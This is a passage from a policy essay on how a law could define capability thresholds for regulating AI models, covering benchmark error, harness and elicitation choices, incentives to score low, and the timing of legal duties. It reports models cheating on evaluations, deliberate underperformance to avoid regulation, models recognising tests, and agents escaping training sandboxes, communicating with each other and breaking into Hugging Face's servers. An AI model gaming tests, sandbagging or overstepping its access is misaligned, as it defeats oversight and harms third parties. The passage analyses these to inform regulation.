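This calculation treats the two models' results as independent, although they answered the same questions. An unusually easy set would have raised both scores, so the comparison is somewhat more reliable than the calculation suggests. But even if the models had differed on only four GPQA questions, and GPT-4o had got all four right, two equally able models would split four such questions four to none, in one direction or the other, one time in eight.

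Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend averaging three runs for GPQA, mathematics and programming. Averaging reduces the random variation between runs, but not the error that comes from GPQA having only 198 questions. GPQA would need about 4,000 similar questions for the gap to be twice the standard error. To save money, they also suggest using only 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-verified, which would increase the error on that benchmark. If a model solved half of those 50 tasks, its score would have a standard error of 7 percentage points.

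A law could define the regulated class by models' scores on a specific set of questions. Exams work similarly, since a student who misses the pass mark by one point fails even though they might have passed with different questions. Developers would know whether the law covered their models, but near the threshold it would still treat equally capable models differently.

The law could instead specify how to treat models whose scores are too close to the threshold to classify with confidence. The range within two standard errors of GPT-4o's score, about 0.75 to 1.23, includes three other models in the table. If the law covered only models clearly above the threshold, it would exempt GPT-4o itself and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 1.108. If it exempted only models clearly below the threshold, it would cover those two as well as Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini.

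Developers can also use a public formula to calculate how much they would gain by failing on purpose. Qwen2.5-72B could get below 0.993 by giving seven more wrong answers on GPQA. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions to raise or lower a score, and they expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to expose cheating. They also argue that a low score would hurt a developer's reputation. That deterrent is weak here because few customers would notice seven more wrong answers, which would also look the same as bad luck.

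### Why a stable ranking is not enough

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the method by altering the data and checking how much the ranking of the models changed. They measured the change with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for completely reversed ones.

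| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
| --- | --- |
| Random noise of 2.5 percentage points | 0.97 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 |
| Random noise of 10 points | 0.72 or 0.82 (the study prints both) |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though they call the analysis preliminary. The ranking is stable. Even with only two benchmarks left, at least about nine in ten pairs keep their order.

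But a legal threshold depends on a few models near the line, and tau gives every pair the same weight. With 33 models there are 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.97 means nine pairs changed places. These were probably models with similar scores, such as GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe their noise levels as large, but the smallest changes the overall score by about 0.13. That is roughly the sampling error calculated above, so chance alone would reorder about as many pairs.

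A model's classification can also change when the ranking doesn't. Suppose a better harness raises every model's score by 0.06. Tau would be 1, but Mistral Large's score would rise to 1.002 and the law would cover it. The regulator could prevent this by retesting the reference model under the new conditions instead of keeping its old score as the threshold.

The robustness checks also don't show that one number is enough to describe a model. The first principal component accounts for 0.69 of the variation between models, the second for 0.18 and the third for 0.06, so the score leaves out nearly a third of the variation. Some of the missing variation may be due to bad data. The table lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73.3 percent on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly above o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that the example has many known failures and that they estimated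 a few missing results. But some of the missing variation must be real, since Mistral Large's strength in mathematics largely disappears in its overall score.

### General ability and particular dangers

A law aimed at dangerous capabilities needs more than a measure of a model's overall capability. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a companion study for the Joint Research Centre, argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk. A model behind the frontier could still help with a cyberattack, and a test of general reasoning might not reveal that a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

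Vanschoren therefore proposes a "dual-trigger" that supplements the general score with safety benchmarks for particular dangers. Every model would take the cheap general tests and some quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that did well on the general tests, raised concerns in the checks, or were intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis would then take more expensive tests for specific dangers. The proposal is less clear about whether a model needs both a high general score and a bad safety result, or only one, to be classed as a systemic risk. If it needs both, the law would still not cover the weaker but dangerous models that are the main reason for adding safety tests.

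Many safety benchmarks also measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests whether a model resists prompts that ask for dangerous or illegal help. Vanschoren reports that many models fail more than 10 percent of the time. A developer can improve this result by training the model to refuse. A trigger based on such results would encourage developers to add safeguards, but it would not reliably identify which models need protection against theft, because a thief could remove the refusals.

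Tests of dangerous abilities avoid this problem, but they are less developed than tests of general ability. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity tests fairly mature, but says tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage, and finds that the field lacks common standards.

Models with similar general capability scores can differ widely in specific dangerous abilities. Anthropic (2026) combines many tests into a capability index, on which Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 167.93 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 169.12. Yet the company estimates that Sonnet 5.5 is much less able to help develop new chemical or biological weapons. Only Opus 5.5 has the broader safeguards that also restrict some biology research. A law based on the index would probably treat the two models alike, unless its threshold fell between their scores.

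Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, has a far lower index score than Opus 5.5, but it did better than two of Anthropic's larger models on one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences. It then had trouble using the predictions to design new sequences, so Anthropic did not consider it more dangerous overall.

General ability still helps rule models out. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 had not reached its higher danger thresholds largely because Opus 5.5, which is better on most tests, had not reached them either. The three-step sequence uses the same reasoning to exempt models with low scores. This works for most models but can fail for a specialised one, such as a model trained mainly on biology that does poorly on MMLU-Pro.

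### How OpenAI and Anthropic applied their thresholds in 2026

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks for them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

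On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had. The model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Because of concerns about contamination, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two unknown flaws while taking it. In tests led by experts, it also found new flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

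OpenAI based its conclusion on all the evidence together, and no single benchmark score was decisive. The perfect ExploitBench score was for known flaws, whereas the definition requires unknown ones. A score of 50% on a 20-item test has a standard error of 11 percentage points, three times that of a GPQA score. Weighing the evidence as a whole was reasonable for a company deciding how carefully to handle its own model. But in court, a developer that wanted to avoid the classification could argue over what counts as "hardened", or whether one browser and one operating system are "many" systems.

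Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

The CB-1 decision is a precaution. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 about as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as reaching the threshold. It had written of one of those models, Claude Mythos 5.1, that it was hard to be fully confident whether any model reaches CB-1. A statute would need to specify whether such doubt is enough to trigger the duties. OpenAI faced the same question in August, when it could not rule out the Critical level but had not yet confirmed it.

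The CB-2 decision rests mainly on expert judgement. In Anthropic's tests, experts found that Opus 5.5 struggled to come up with new ideas and sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts. It also made errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. Mythos 5.1 had the same weaknesses. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the earlier decision, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably did not reach CB-2, but criticises how much that decision depended on a few people's subjective judgements. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three assessed how much the model could help with chemical weapons.

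Even Anthropic's own wording has been hard to apply. In June 2026, its *Claude Fable 5* described the CB-2 decision for Mythos 5 as much less clear than for earlier models. The company thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By then Anthropic had changed the definition of CB-2. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the earlier version was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new one requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but Mythos 5 might well have reached CB-2 under the earlier wording, since a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers would presumably help a moderately resourced team too.

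### Which kind a statute could state precisely

A legislature could write the composite score into law almost word for word. The law would have to specify the version of each benchmark, the testing conditions, the formula, the threshold and a rule for close results. A developer could then work out its model's score and know whether the law applied, without asking anyone what "similar" or "most advanced" means. But although the wording would be precise, the measurement would still be uncertain by several science questions, and the score is only indirectly related to the dangers the law is meant to address.

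The companies' definitions, such as CB-2, describe something a legislature would plausibly want to regulate, but no calculation can determine whether a model has met them. A statute that used such a definition would need an authority to decide and give its reasons, much as the Commission does when it designates a model under the AI Act.

A law could also set a numerical threshold on a test for one danger. Anthropic does something like this for AI research, using an internal test made from real engineering problems that its staff have solved. It thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score 85 percent. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 percent, a gap too large for sampling error to matter unless the test is very small. A statute could state this kind of threshold as precisely as one based on the composite score, and the test would measure the danger more directly.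 But the 85 percent figure is a judgement, and Anthropic does not rely on it alone. It also considers whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress. A legislature would need a separate test for each danger and would miss any danger it had not thought of.

The general score is therefore best used to decide which models must take the more specific tests. It costs little to measure, can be stated exactly, and doesn't require anyone to predict which dangers will appear. An error near the threshold would then do limited harm, because a developer in Mistral's position would at worst have to run more tests. If the same score triggered all the duties for models with systemic risk, whether the developer had to meet them could depend on four answers on a science test.

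## Specifying how hard testers must try

Chance can shift a benchmark result by several questions even when every tester runs the test the same way. When testers run it differently, the same model's score can change by tens of points, as in the invented example of the 100 flawed programs. The same happens with real models, whose scores depend on the harness, the limits on computing and the rule for marking answers.

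### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so a model must work out the rules by playing. Its maker, ARC Prize, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses in September 2026. The standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much the model thinks before it acts.

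| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A law with a cut-off of 80 percent would cover Astra at every setting on the Provider Adapter and at no setting on the standard harness. The Provider Adapter run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $19,000, while the standard harness run that scored 62.7 percent cost about $26,000, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the difference.

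OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while Sol produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in showing a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its explanation.

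News coverage then compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent. A regulator using Sol as a reference model could make the same mistake by comparing a new model's score with an old one from a weaker harness.

ARC Prize now publishes both figures because they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. For a law about what people could do with a model, the Provider Adapter figure is more relevant, since OpenAI's customers can use those features.

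The rule for marking attempts can affect a result as much as the harness does. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. Sol often cheated when METR tested it in June, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) normally marks cheating attempts as failures, which gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

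Suppose a law's cut-off were 16 hours, the minimum METR had estimated for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Sol would be exempt under METR's usual rule and covered under either alternative. Even if a court chose one rule, 16 hours would still lie inside the first two intervals. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long.

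If a statute adopted METR's usual rule, a model that cheated more would get a lower score and could bring its developer fewer duties. Counting every cheat as a success is no better, because finding a hidden answer is different from doing the task, although in a cybersecurity test it may be the skill being tested. The best solution is usually to repair the test and run it again. METR considered none of its three figures robust and relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. A statute with only a numerical cut-off would not allow that kind of judgement.

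A limit on the length of answers can lower scores even more. DeepSeek-R1 ranks third from the bottom in the example table from Hobbhahn and colleagues because it kept running out of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. It scored 7.1 percent on GPQA-diamond, where random guessing among the four options would give about 25 percent. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is based on, ranks fifth. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview may have had a similar problem, since it scored 80.5 percent in programming but only 2.7 percent on the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro.

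Hobbhahn and colleagues describe R1's elicitation as broken. The failure was accidental, and the testers were experts using ordinary question sets. A regulator that accepted the result would have exempted what was probably one of the stronger models in the table.

### What a failed test shows

If a model writes a working attack under fair conditions, testers know it has that ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have used a poor harness, set too low a token limit or given up too soon. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, notes that people have repeatedly drawn previously unseen abilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

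A single sound demonstration that a model has the capability could be enough to bring it under the law, but a failure to find the capability should count only if the testers recorded what they tried. An exemption based on failed tests would also have to be provisional, since a later tester might succeed.

Successes can also mislead, through contamination, cheating or a lucky guess. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the EU, that elicitation can produce errors in both directions. Too little effort hides abilities, but testers can also overfit by adjusting prompts so closely to one test that the result no longer holds elsewhere. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and METR saw Sol reason about its evaluation environment.

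### The effect of repeated attempts

Testers can raise a model's score by letting it try again. If its chance of solving a problem in one attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model with a 5 percent chance per attempt fails ten times in a row about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10), so it succeeds at least once about 40 percent of the time.

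| Success in one attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | Nearly 100% |

In the earlier example of 100 flawed programs and a cut-off of 60, a model with a 5 percent chance of solving each program on any one attempt would solve about 5 of them with one attempt each and about 40 with ten. With eighteen attempts each, it would solve just over 60, and the law would cover it.

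Real models don't have the same chance on every problem. A model that always solves the same 5 programs and never the other 95 also scores 5 on a single attempt, but still scores 5 after a hundred. When the average chance is 5 percent and attempts are independent, the highest expected score from ten attempts is 40. Testers therefore can't calculate a ten-attempt score from a one-attempt score, so the law has to state the number of attempts and the testers have to run them.

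Developers already publish results of both kinds. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reports that Astra scored 99.2 percent "within four attempts" on a test of analysing compiled programs. If the attempts were independent, a 70 percent success rate per attempt could produce that figure.

The right number of attempts depends on the danger. Someone attacking a copy of a program on their own computer can see whether each attempt works, so they can keep trying until one does. Someone who asks ten times how to grow a pathogen may get one correct answer but be unable to tell which it is. An attacker whose first failure would alert the target also gains little from later attempts. Counting the best of ten attempts makes sense in the first case but would exaggerate the danger in the other two.

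### Three possible standards

The most predictable standard is a fixed protocol, which sets every condition in advance. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose one that requires models to reason step by step without seeing worked examples. For longer software tasks, the harness must include a command line, a way to run Python and a tool for editing code. Two laboratories following such a protocol should get similar results, and a developer can find out cheaply whether the law applies.

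But the protocol has to specify the settings that affect scores. The conditions that Hobbhahn and colleagues list for the question benchmarks do not include a token limit, the setting that ruined R1's score. They suggest that the regulator could supply the complete test software, which would fill this gap. They also argue that the harness need not be the best possible one, because the aim is only to compare models. But their own table is evidence that a protocol can treat every model identically and still put some at a disadvantage, since the token limit ruined R1's score but left most other models with plausible ones.

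A law could instead count the best result that anyone demonstrates. This makes sense because a success is better evidence that a model has a capability than a failure is that it lacks one. It also lets outside researchers expose weak testing by a developer. But the developer could never be sure that its model was exempt, because someone else might build a better harness two years after release. With unlimited attempts, almost any model that occasionally succeeds would eventually reach the cut-off. And if testers may train the model further without limit, the result may reflect their work more than the original model.

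A third possibility is to base the trigger on what a defined actor could get from the model with a stated budget. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can use to comply with the AI Act, describes such an actor in the context of protecting models from theft. Its attackers are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals and spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A legislature could reuse this wording in a capability trigger that covers any model such a team could get to solve 60 of the 100 programs.

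The phrase "could get" requires a forecast, which was one of the weaknesses of SB 1047's equivalence clause. A clearer rule would give qualified testers the budget and count the best result they obtain with it. They would seldom need to spend all of it. The €1 million would pay for about forty full runs of ARC-AGI-3 at the price of Astra's best run on the standard harness, and testers could stop as soon as the model reached the cut-off.

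A stated budget ties the testing effort to the danger and gives testers a reason to stop. It also limits repeated attempts, because each one costs money. But a fixed sum buys more computing as prices fall, so an unchanged model could cross the cut-off in a later year. That is inconvenient for the developer, though criminals would benefit from the lower prices too. The legislature must also decide whom it is worried about. Ten professionals may be a sensible choice for representing cybercriminals, but a poor one for representing a government weapons programme. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold already specifies an actor, someone with a basic technical background, but no budget.

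A fixed protocol is probably good enough for testing general ability, provided that its result only determines who must take further tests. A standard based on a defined actor and budget is better suited to dangerous abilities. The best demonstrated result is a good reason to reopen a case, but using it as the only standard would leave every exemption uncertain.

### Elicitation duties in Europe and current guidance

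The EU's Code already requires developers to use "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation, and the European Commission's glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. The techniques must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model during the test. The Code's examples include adjusting the computing power available during the test, improving the harness and tools, rewriting prompts and training the model further.

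The Code also sets two minimum levels. Testers must be able to elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it in the scenario under study, and they must match how customers are expected to use it, including the harness and tools. The expected-use minimum would probably have settled the dispute over Sol, because OpenAI already used both missing settings in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex. The misuse minimum is less definite because the Code doesn't specify a budget for likely misusers, as it does for thieves.

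Other provisions concern resources. Testing teams should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals don't hide its abilities. They also need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineers to fix bugs that lower the score. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. Some of these measures are already in use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares leading developers, records flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results over five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

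These duties come too late to work as a trigger, because they apply only to developers whose models are already in the systemic-risk class. A developer whose weak tests keep its model out of that class has no duty under the Code to test it better. The presumption at 10^25 operations reduces this problem, because it applies whatever the test results are. A law without a compute threshold would have to include its elicitation standard in the trigger itself.

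Guidance from evaluators helps with parts of that standard. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that testers should mark all models' answers in the same way but may use different prompts for different models when the aim is to find each one's best performance. It also says they should record every change to the test procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the result. A regulator could use this record to judge whether a model failed despite serious effort by the testers.

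The Network doesn't settle whether it is good practice to run a version of a test that uses less computing power. It also excludes tests of models that use tools over long tasks, where the choice of harness matters most, and refers readers to other guidance for these. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a US draft open for comment until March 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A statute that required only "good practice" would therefore leave much of the standard undecided.

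Legislators can allow for some of this uncertainty by setting the cut-off below the level that worries them. A sample safety framework from METR (2025) combines state-of-the-art elicitation with safety margins. If a model capable of scoring 60 would be dangerous and testers might underestimate its ability by 15 points, the cut-off could be 45. However, the law would then also cover some models whose true ability is below 60.

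### The incentive to score low

Developers normally want high scores because customers and investors compare them. OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's low score of 13.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3, looked for the cause and published settings that nearly tripled the result. If a higher score had brought legal duties, the company would have had a good reason to leave the low one alone. It could have done so honestly, since the official harness had produced that score. That makes weak elicitation harder to punish than deception such as Volkswagen's defeat device, which made cars run more cleanly during emissions tests.

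Under the EU's Code, low scores can already exempt a developer from arranging independent external tests. The model must count as "similarly safe or safer", which requires, among other conditions, that it score no higher on suitable benchmarks than an accepted reference model. To limit abuse, the Code applies its testing rules to these benchmarks and requires a wide safety margin for errors.

Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish between making a model perform worse and not trying to get its best performance. They rely mainly on reputation to deter both. Reputation gives developers some reason to seek high scores in programming or mathematics, which they advertise, but almost none for a dangerous ability that no developer would advertise, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Customers might even welcome a low score there. Vanschoren notes that general scores can miss such abilities,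 so a company could keep its reputation for a strong model while reporting poor results on the tests that could trigger regulation.

Hobbhahn and colleagues' ban on training on the test questions covers changes to the model but not a poor harness or a low token limit. It also needs careful wording so that it doesn't discourage developers from removing dangerous knowledge, which regulators should want them to do. A lower score is accurate if the model has lost the ability, but not if the model merely fails to show it. Distinguishing the two cases takes determined elicitation, which the developer may have avoided.

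Their last remedy lets the regulator's result take precedence if it is substantially better, but only when the regulator uses "the same methods" that the developer claimed to have used. The rule would expose a developer that reported a false score or ran a good method carelessly, but not one that openly chose a weak method. If a company had declared the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness for Astra, a regulator that obtained 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter would still have to accept 62.7 percent.

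The law could close this gap by giving precedence to the best result obtained within the required standard, such as a stated budget. It could also require developers to disclose their best result under any conditions and to test with at least the tools they sell. A company could then no longer advertise one score and report a much lower one to the regulator. These rules would not reveal an ability that the company never looked for, so the regulator would still need access to the model and money for its own tests.

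## When the test can be run: the gap before and during training

A regulator with access and money can test a model well, but only once the model exists. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, but it doesn't learn what the model can do until months later. By then, some of the duties in an AI law should already have applied.

### From planning to later upgrades

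A large training run needs chips, electricity and a schedule, so the developer has to decide its approximate size in advance. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues describe this as one of the main advantages of using compute as a trigger. Capability test results, by contrast, come in stages. Pre-training produces a model that can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. Post-training, the later stage of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, teaches it to answer questions and use tools. Testers can see something close to the model's full ability only after that stage.

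| Stage | Training compute | Test results | Duties that need a trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Estimate | None for this model | Notifying the regulator, preparing security |
| Pre-training | Running total | Partial, from saved copies | Protecting the weights |
| Post-training | Close to final | Partial and changing fast | Containing and monitoring the model |
| Internal testing and use | Final | First full results | Risk assessment, limits on use by staff |
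| Release | Final | Full results | Release conditions |
| Later upgrades | May rise a little | Out of date until repeated | New assessment, incident reports |

Test results fit the duties in the lower half of the table because a regulator can wait for them before deciding whether a model may go on sale, and with what safeguards. After release, information about actual use can add to the test results. In July 2026, the EU's AI Office discussed this with companies that had signed its code of practice, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

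The duties in the upper half need to apply before the test results come in. A model's weights are its parameters stored as files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. A thief could copy them before training ends, and a security duty triggered by a later test would come too late to prevent that. Strong security also takes time to build, so a developer that starts only after seeing the results will be without it in the meantime.

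OpenAI first warned on 7 August 2026 that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, confirmed it on 1 September and released the model on 3 September. A legal duty that began with the confirmed finding would have applied for two days before release, although OpenAI had known of the possible danger for more than three weeks.

OpenAI acted before it was certain. In mid-August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work on stronger safeguards "across all stages of the training process". According to OpenAI's safety documentation, the measures for Astra and similar models included stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies. Under the company's framework, a Critical model "requires stronger safeguards during development", but if a statute copied this wording, the duty would begin only when development was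 nearly over.

### Incidents during training and testing

Duties about how a developer trains models have the same problem. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It had not enabled internet access in many of the training environments, or any way for the agents (copies of a model working on tasks with tools) to communicate with each other. The agents found ways to reach the internet and to communicate. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share models and datasets.

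| Date in 2026 | Activity | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 May | Training | An agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through an internal software service and failed |
| 12 May | Training | Another agent left a note on the service, asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Research workloads | Agents had gained internet access through the service |
| 26 June | Cybersecurity test | Agents gained administrator access to the service |
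| 4 July | Cybersecurity test | Heavy use by agents knocked the service out |
| 8 July | Cybersecurity test | After repairs, agents got back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Cybersecurity test | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–21 July | Response | OpenAI detected suspicious activity, linked it to the break-in and disclosed its part |

In the July break-in, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop them. One of its teams had noticed some of the behaviour in late May. After a monitoring alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

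METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) supports OpenAI's account of the July events. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had taken part in the attack. The investigation didn't cover the incidents in training, for which OpenAI's account is the only evidence.

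A trigger tied to release would have missed the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The EU's rules might have missed it too, because they exclude research models. A law meant to prevent accidents inside a company has to cover models the company doesn't release.

The break-in also happened during a capability evaluation. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full ability, as good elicitation requires. A duty to contain such a test has to apply before the test is run, so it must depend on something the developer already knows rather than on the test's result.

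Capability was only part of the cause. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during these tests and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions. A capability trigger can therefore identify models that could break out and need containment, but it can't predict whether they will try.

Since the incident, OpenAI has required automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model with "GPT‑5.6 Sol capability or higher" during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations where the model uses tools. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Because this capability trigger applies during training, the company has to judge whether an unfinished model is at least as capable as Sol, the reference model.

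### Forecasting from smaller runs

One way to make that judgement is to train a series of small models, each with more compute than the last, and extend the trend to the planned size. Heim and Koessler describe the scaling laws behind this method, in which a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data, falls along a fairly regular curve as training compute rises. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, but a law about dangerous capabilities needs a forecast of one particular skill, which is much harder to make.

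Part of the difficulty is that the chances of success on each step of a task multiply. Suppose each of the 100 flawed programs in the earlier example takes ten steps to exploit, and a model has to get every step right. If its chance of success is *p* on each step, and the steps are independent, it exploits a program with probability *p*^10.

| Success on each step | Programs solved out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
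| 50% | 0.1 |
| 60% | 0.6 |
| 80% | 11 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 95% | 60 |
| 98% | 82 |

The small models would be at the top of this table. Models that get 50 and 60 percent of the steps right will each usually solve one program or none, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate. The larger model then appears to gain the skill suddenly, even if its success on each step has risen steadily. This may account for some of the "occasional surprising leaps" in performance that Pistillo and colleagues mention.

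Testers can get a clearer trend by giving credit for each completed step, if they know what the steps are. But a small error still matters near the cut-off. If they forecast a success rate of 93 to 97 percent on each step, the model could solve from 48 to 74 programs. With a cut-off of 60, they couldn't tell whether the law would cover the model.

Forecasts based on pre-training also leave out improvements made afterwards. Heim and Koessler cite a 5- to 20-fold gain from these improvements. They report that training compute has grown about fourfold each year, so that gain would equal roughly one to two years of growth.

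The second International AI Safety Report, a review of the wider evidence that more than 100 experts produced in February 2026, describes how models acquire new capabilities as "often difficult to predict, even for developers", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). That general judgement gives no typical prediction error that a legislature could use to set a safety margin.

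The July incident shows another limit of forecasting from size. The research model that drove the break-in was comparable in scale to Sol. Sol's agents also took part, but the research model's did most of the damage. METR uses OpenAI's name for it, the "highly-persistent internal model", which suggests that the important difference was how long it kept trying. A forecast based on compute would have been similar for both models, and a forecast of skill might have been too.

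Smaller runs are still useful before a developer commits to a large one. In late August, OpenAI was holding off on its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. A problem in a small run is a good reason to delay the large one, but finding none is weaker evidence, because the larger model may have abilities the smaller one lacks.

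Developers that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already have to forecast capabilities. They divide each systemic risk into tiers, usually defined by what a model can do, and include at least one tier that their model has not reached. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or joint forecasts with other developers. Developers must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

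Suppose a company estimates in January that it has a 20 percent chance of passing its highest tier by June and a 60 percent chance by December. The regulator could ask whether stronger security will be ready by June, since there is a one-in-five chance it will be needed by then. Over several years, the regulator could also compare the forecasts with what happened. If a company's models kept reaching new tiers in months when the company had forecast only a 10 percent chance, the regulator would have reason to distrust its next forecast.

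These forecasts are for planning and don't determine which models the law covers. Using them to decide coverage would give developers a reason to forecast late dates, and such forecasts are hard to disprove in advance. It would be safer to let a forecast bring a model under the law early but never exempt one.

### Testing during training

A developer can also test the model before it is finished. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment, so that training can resume after a failure. Testers can run the copy while training continues.

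The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to choose points in a model's life at which they will run lighter tests, which may be automated and don't have to meet the standards for a full evaluation. They can define these points by training compute, time, stage of development or the number of people with access, among other things. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that signatories must judge the risks acceptable before they proceed with development, so the test results can affect whether training continues.

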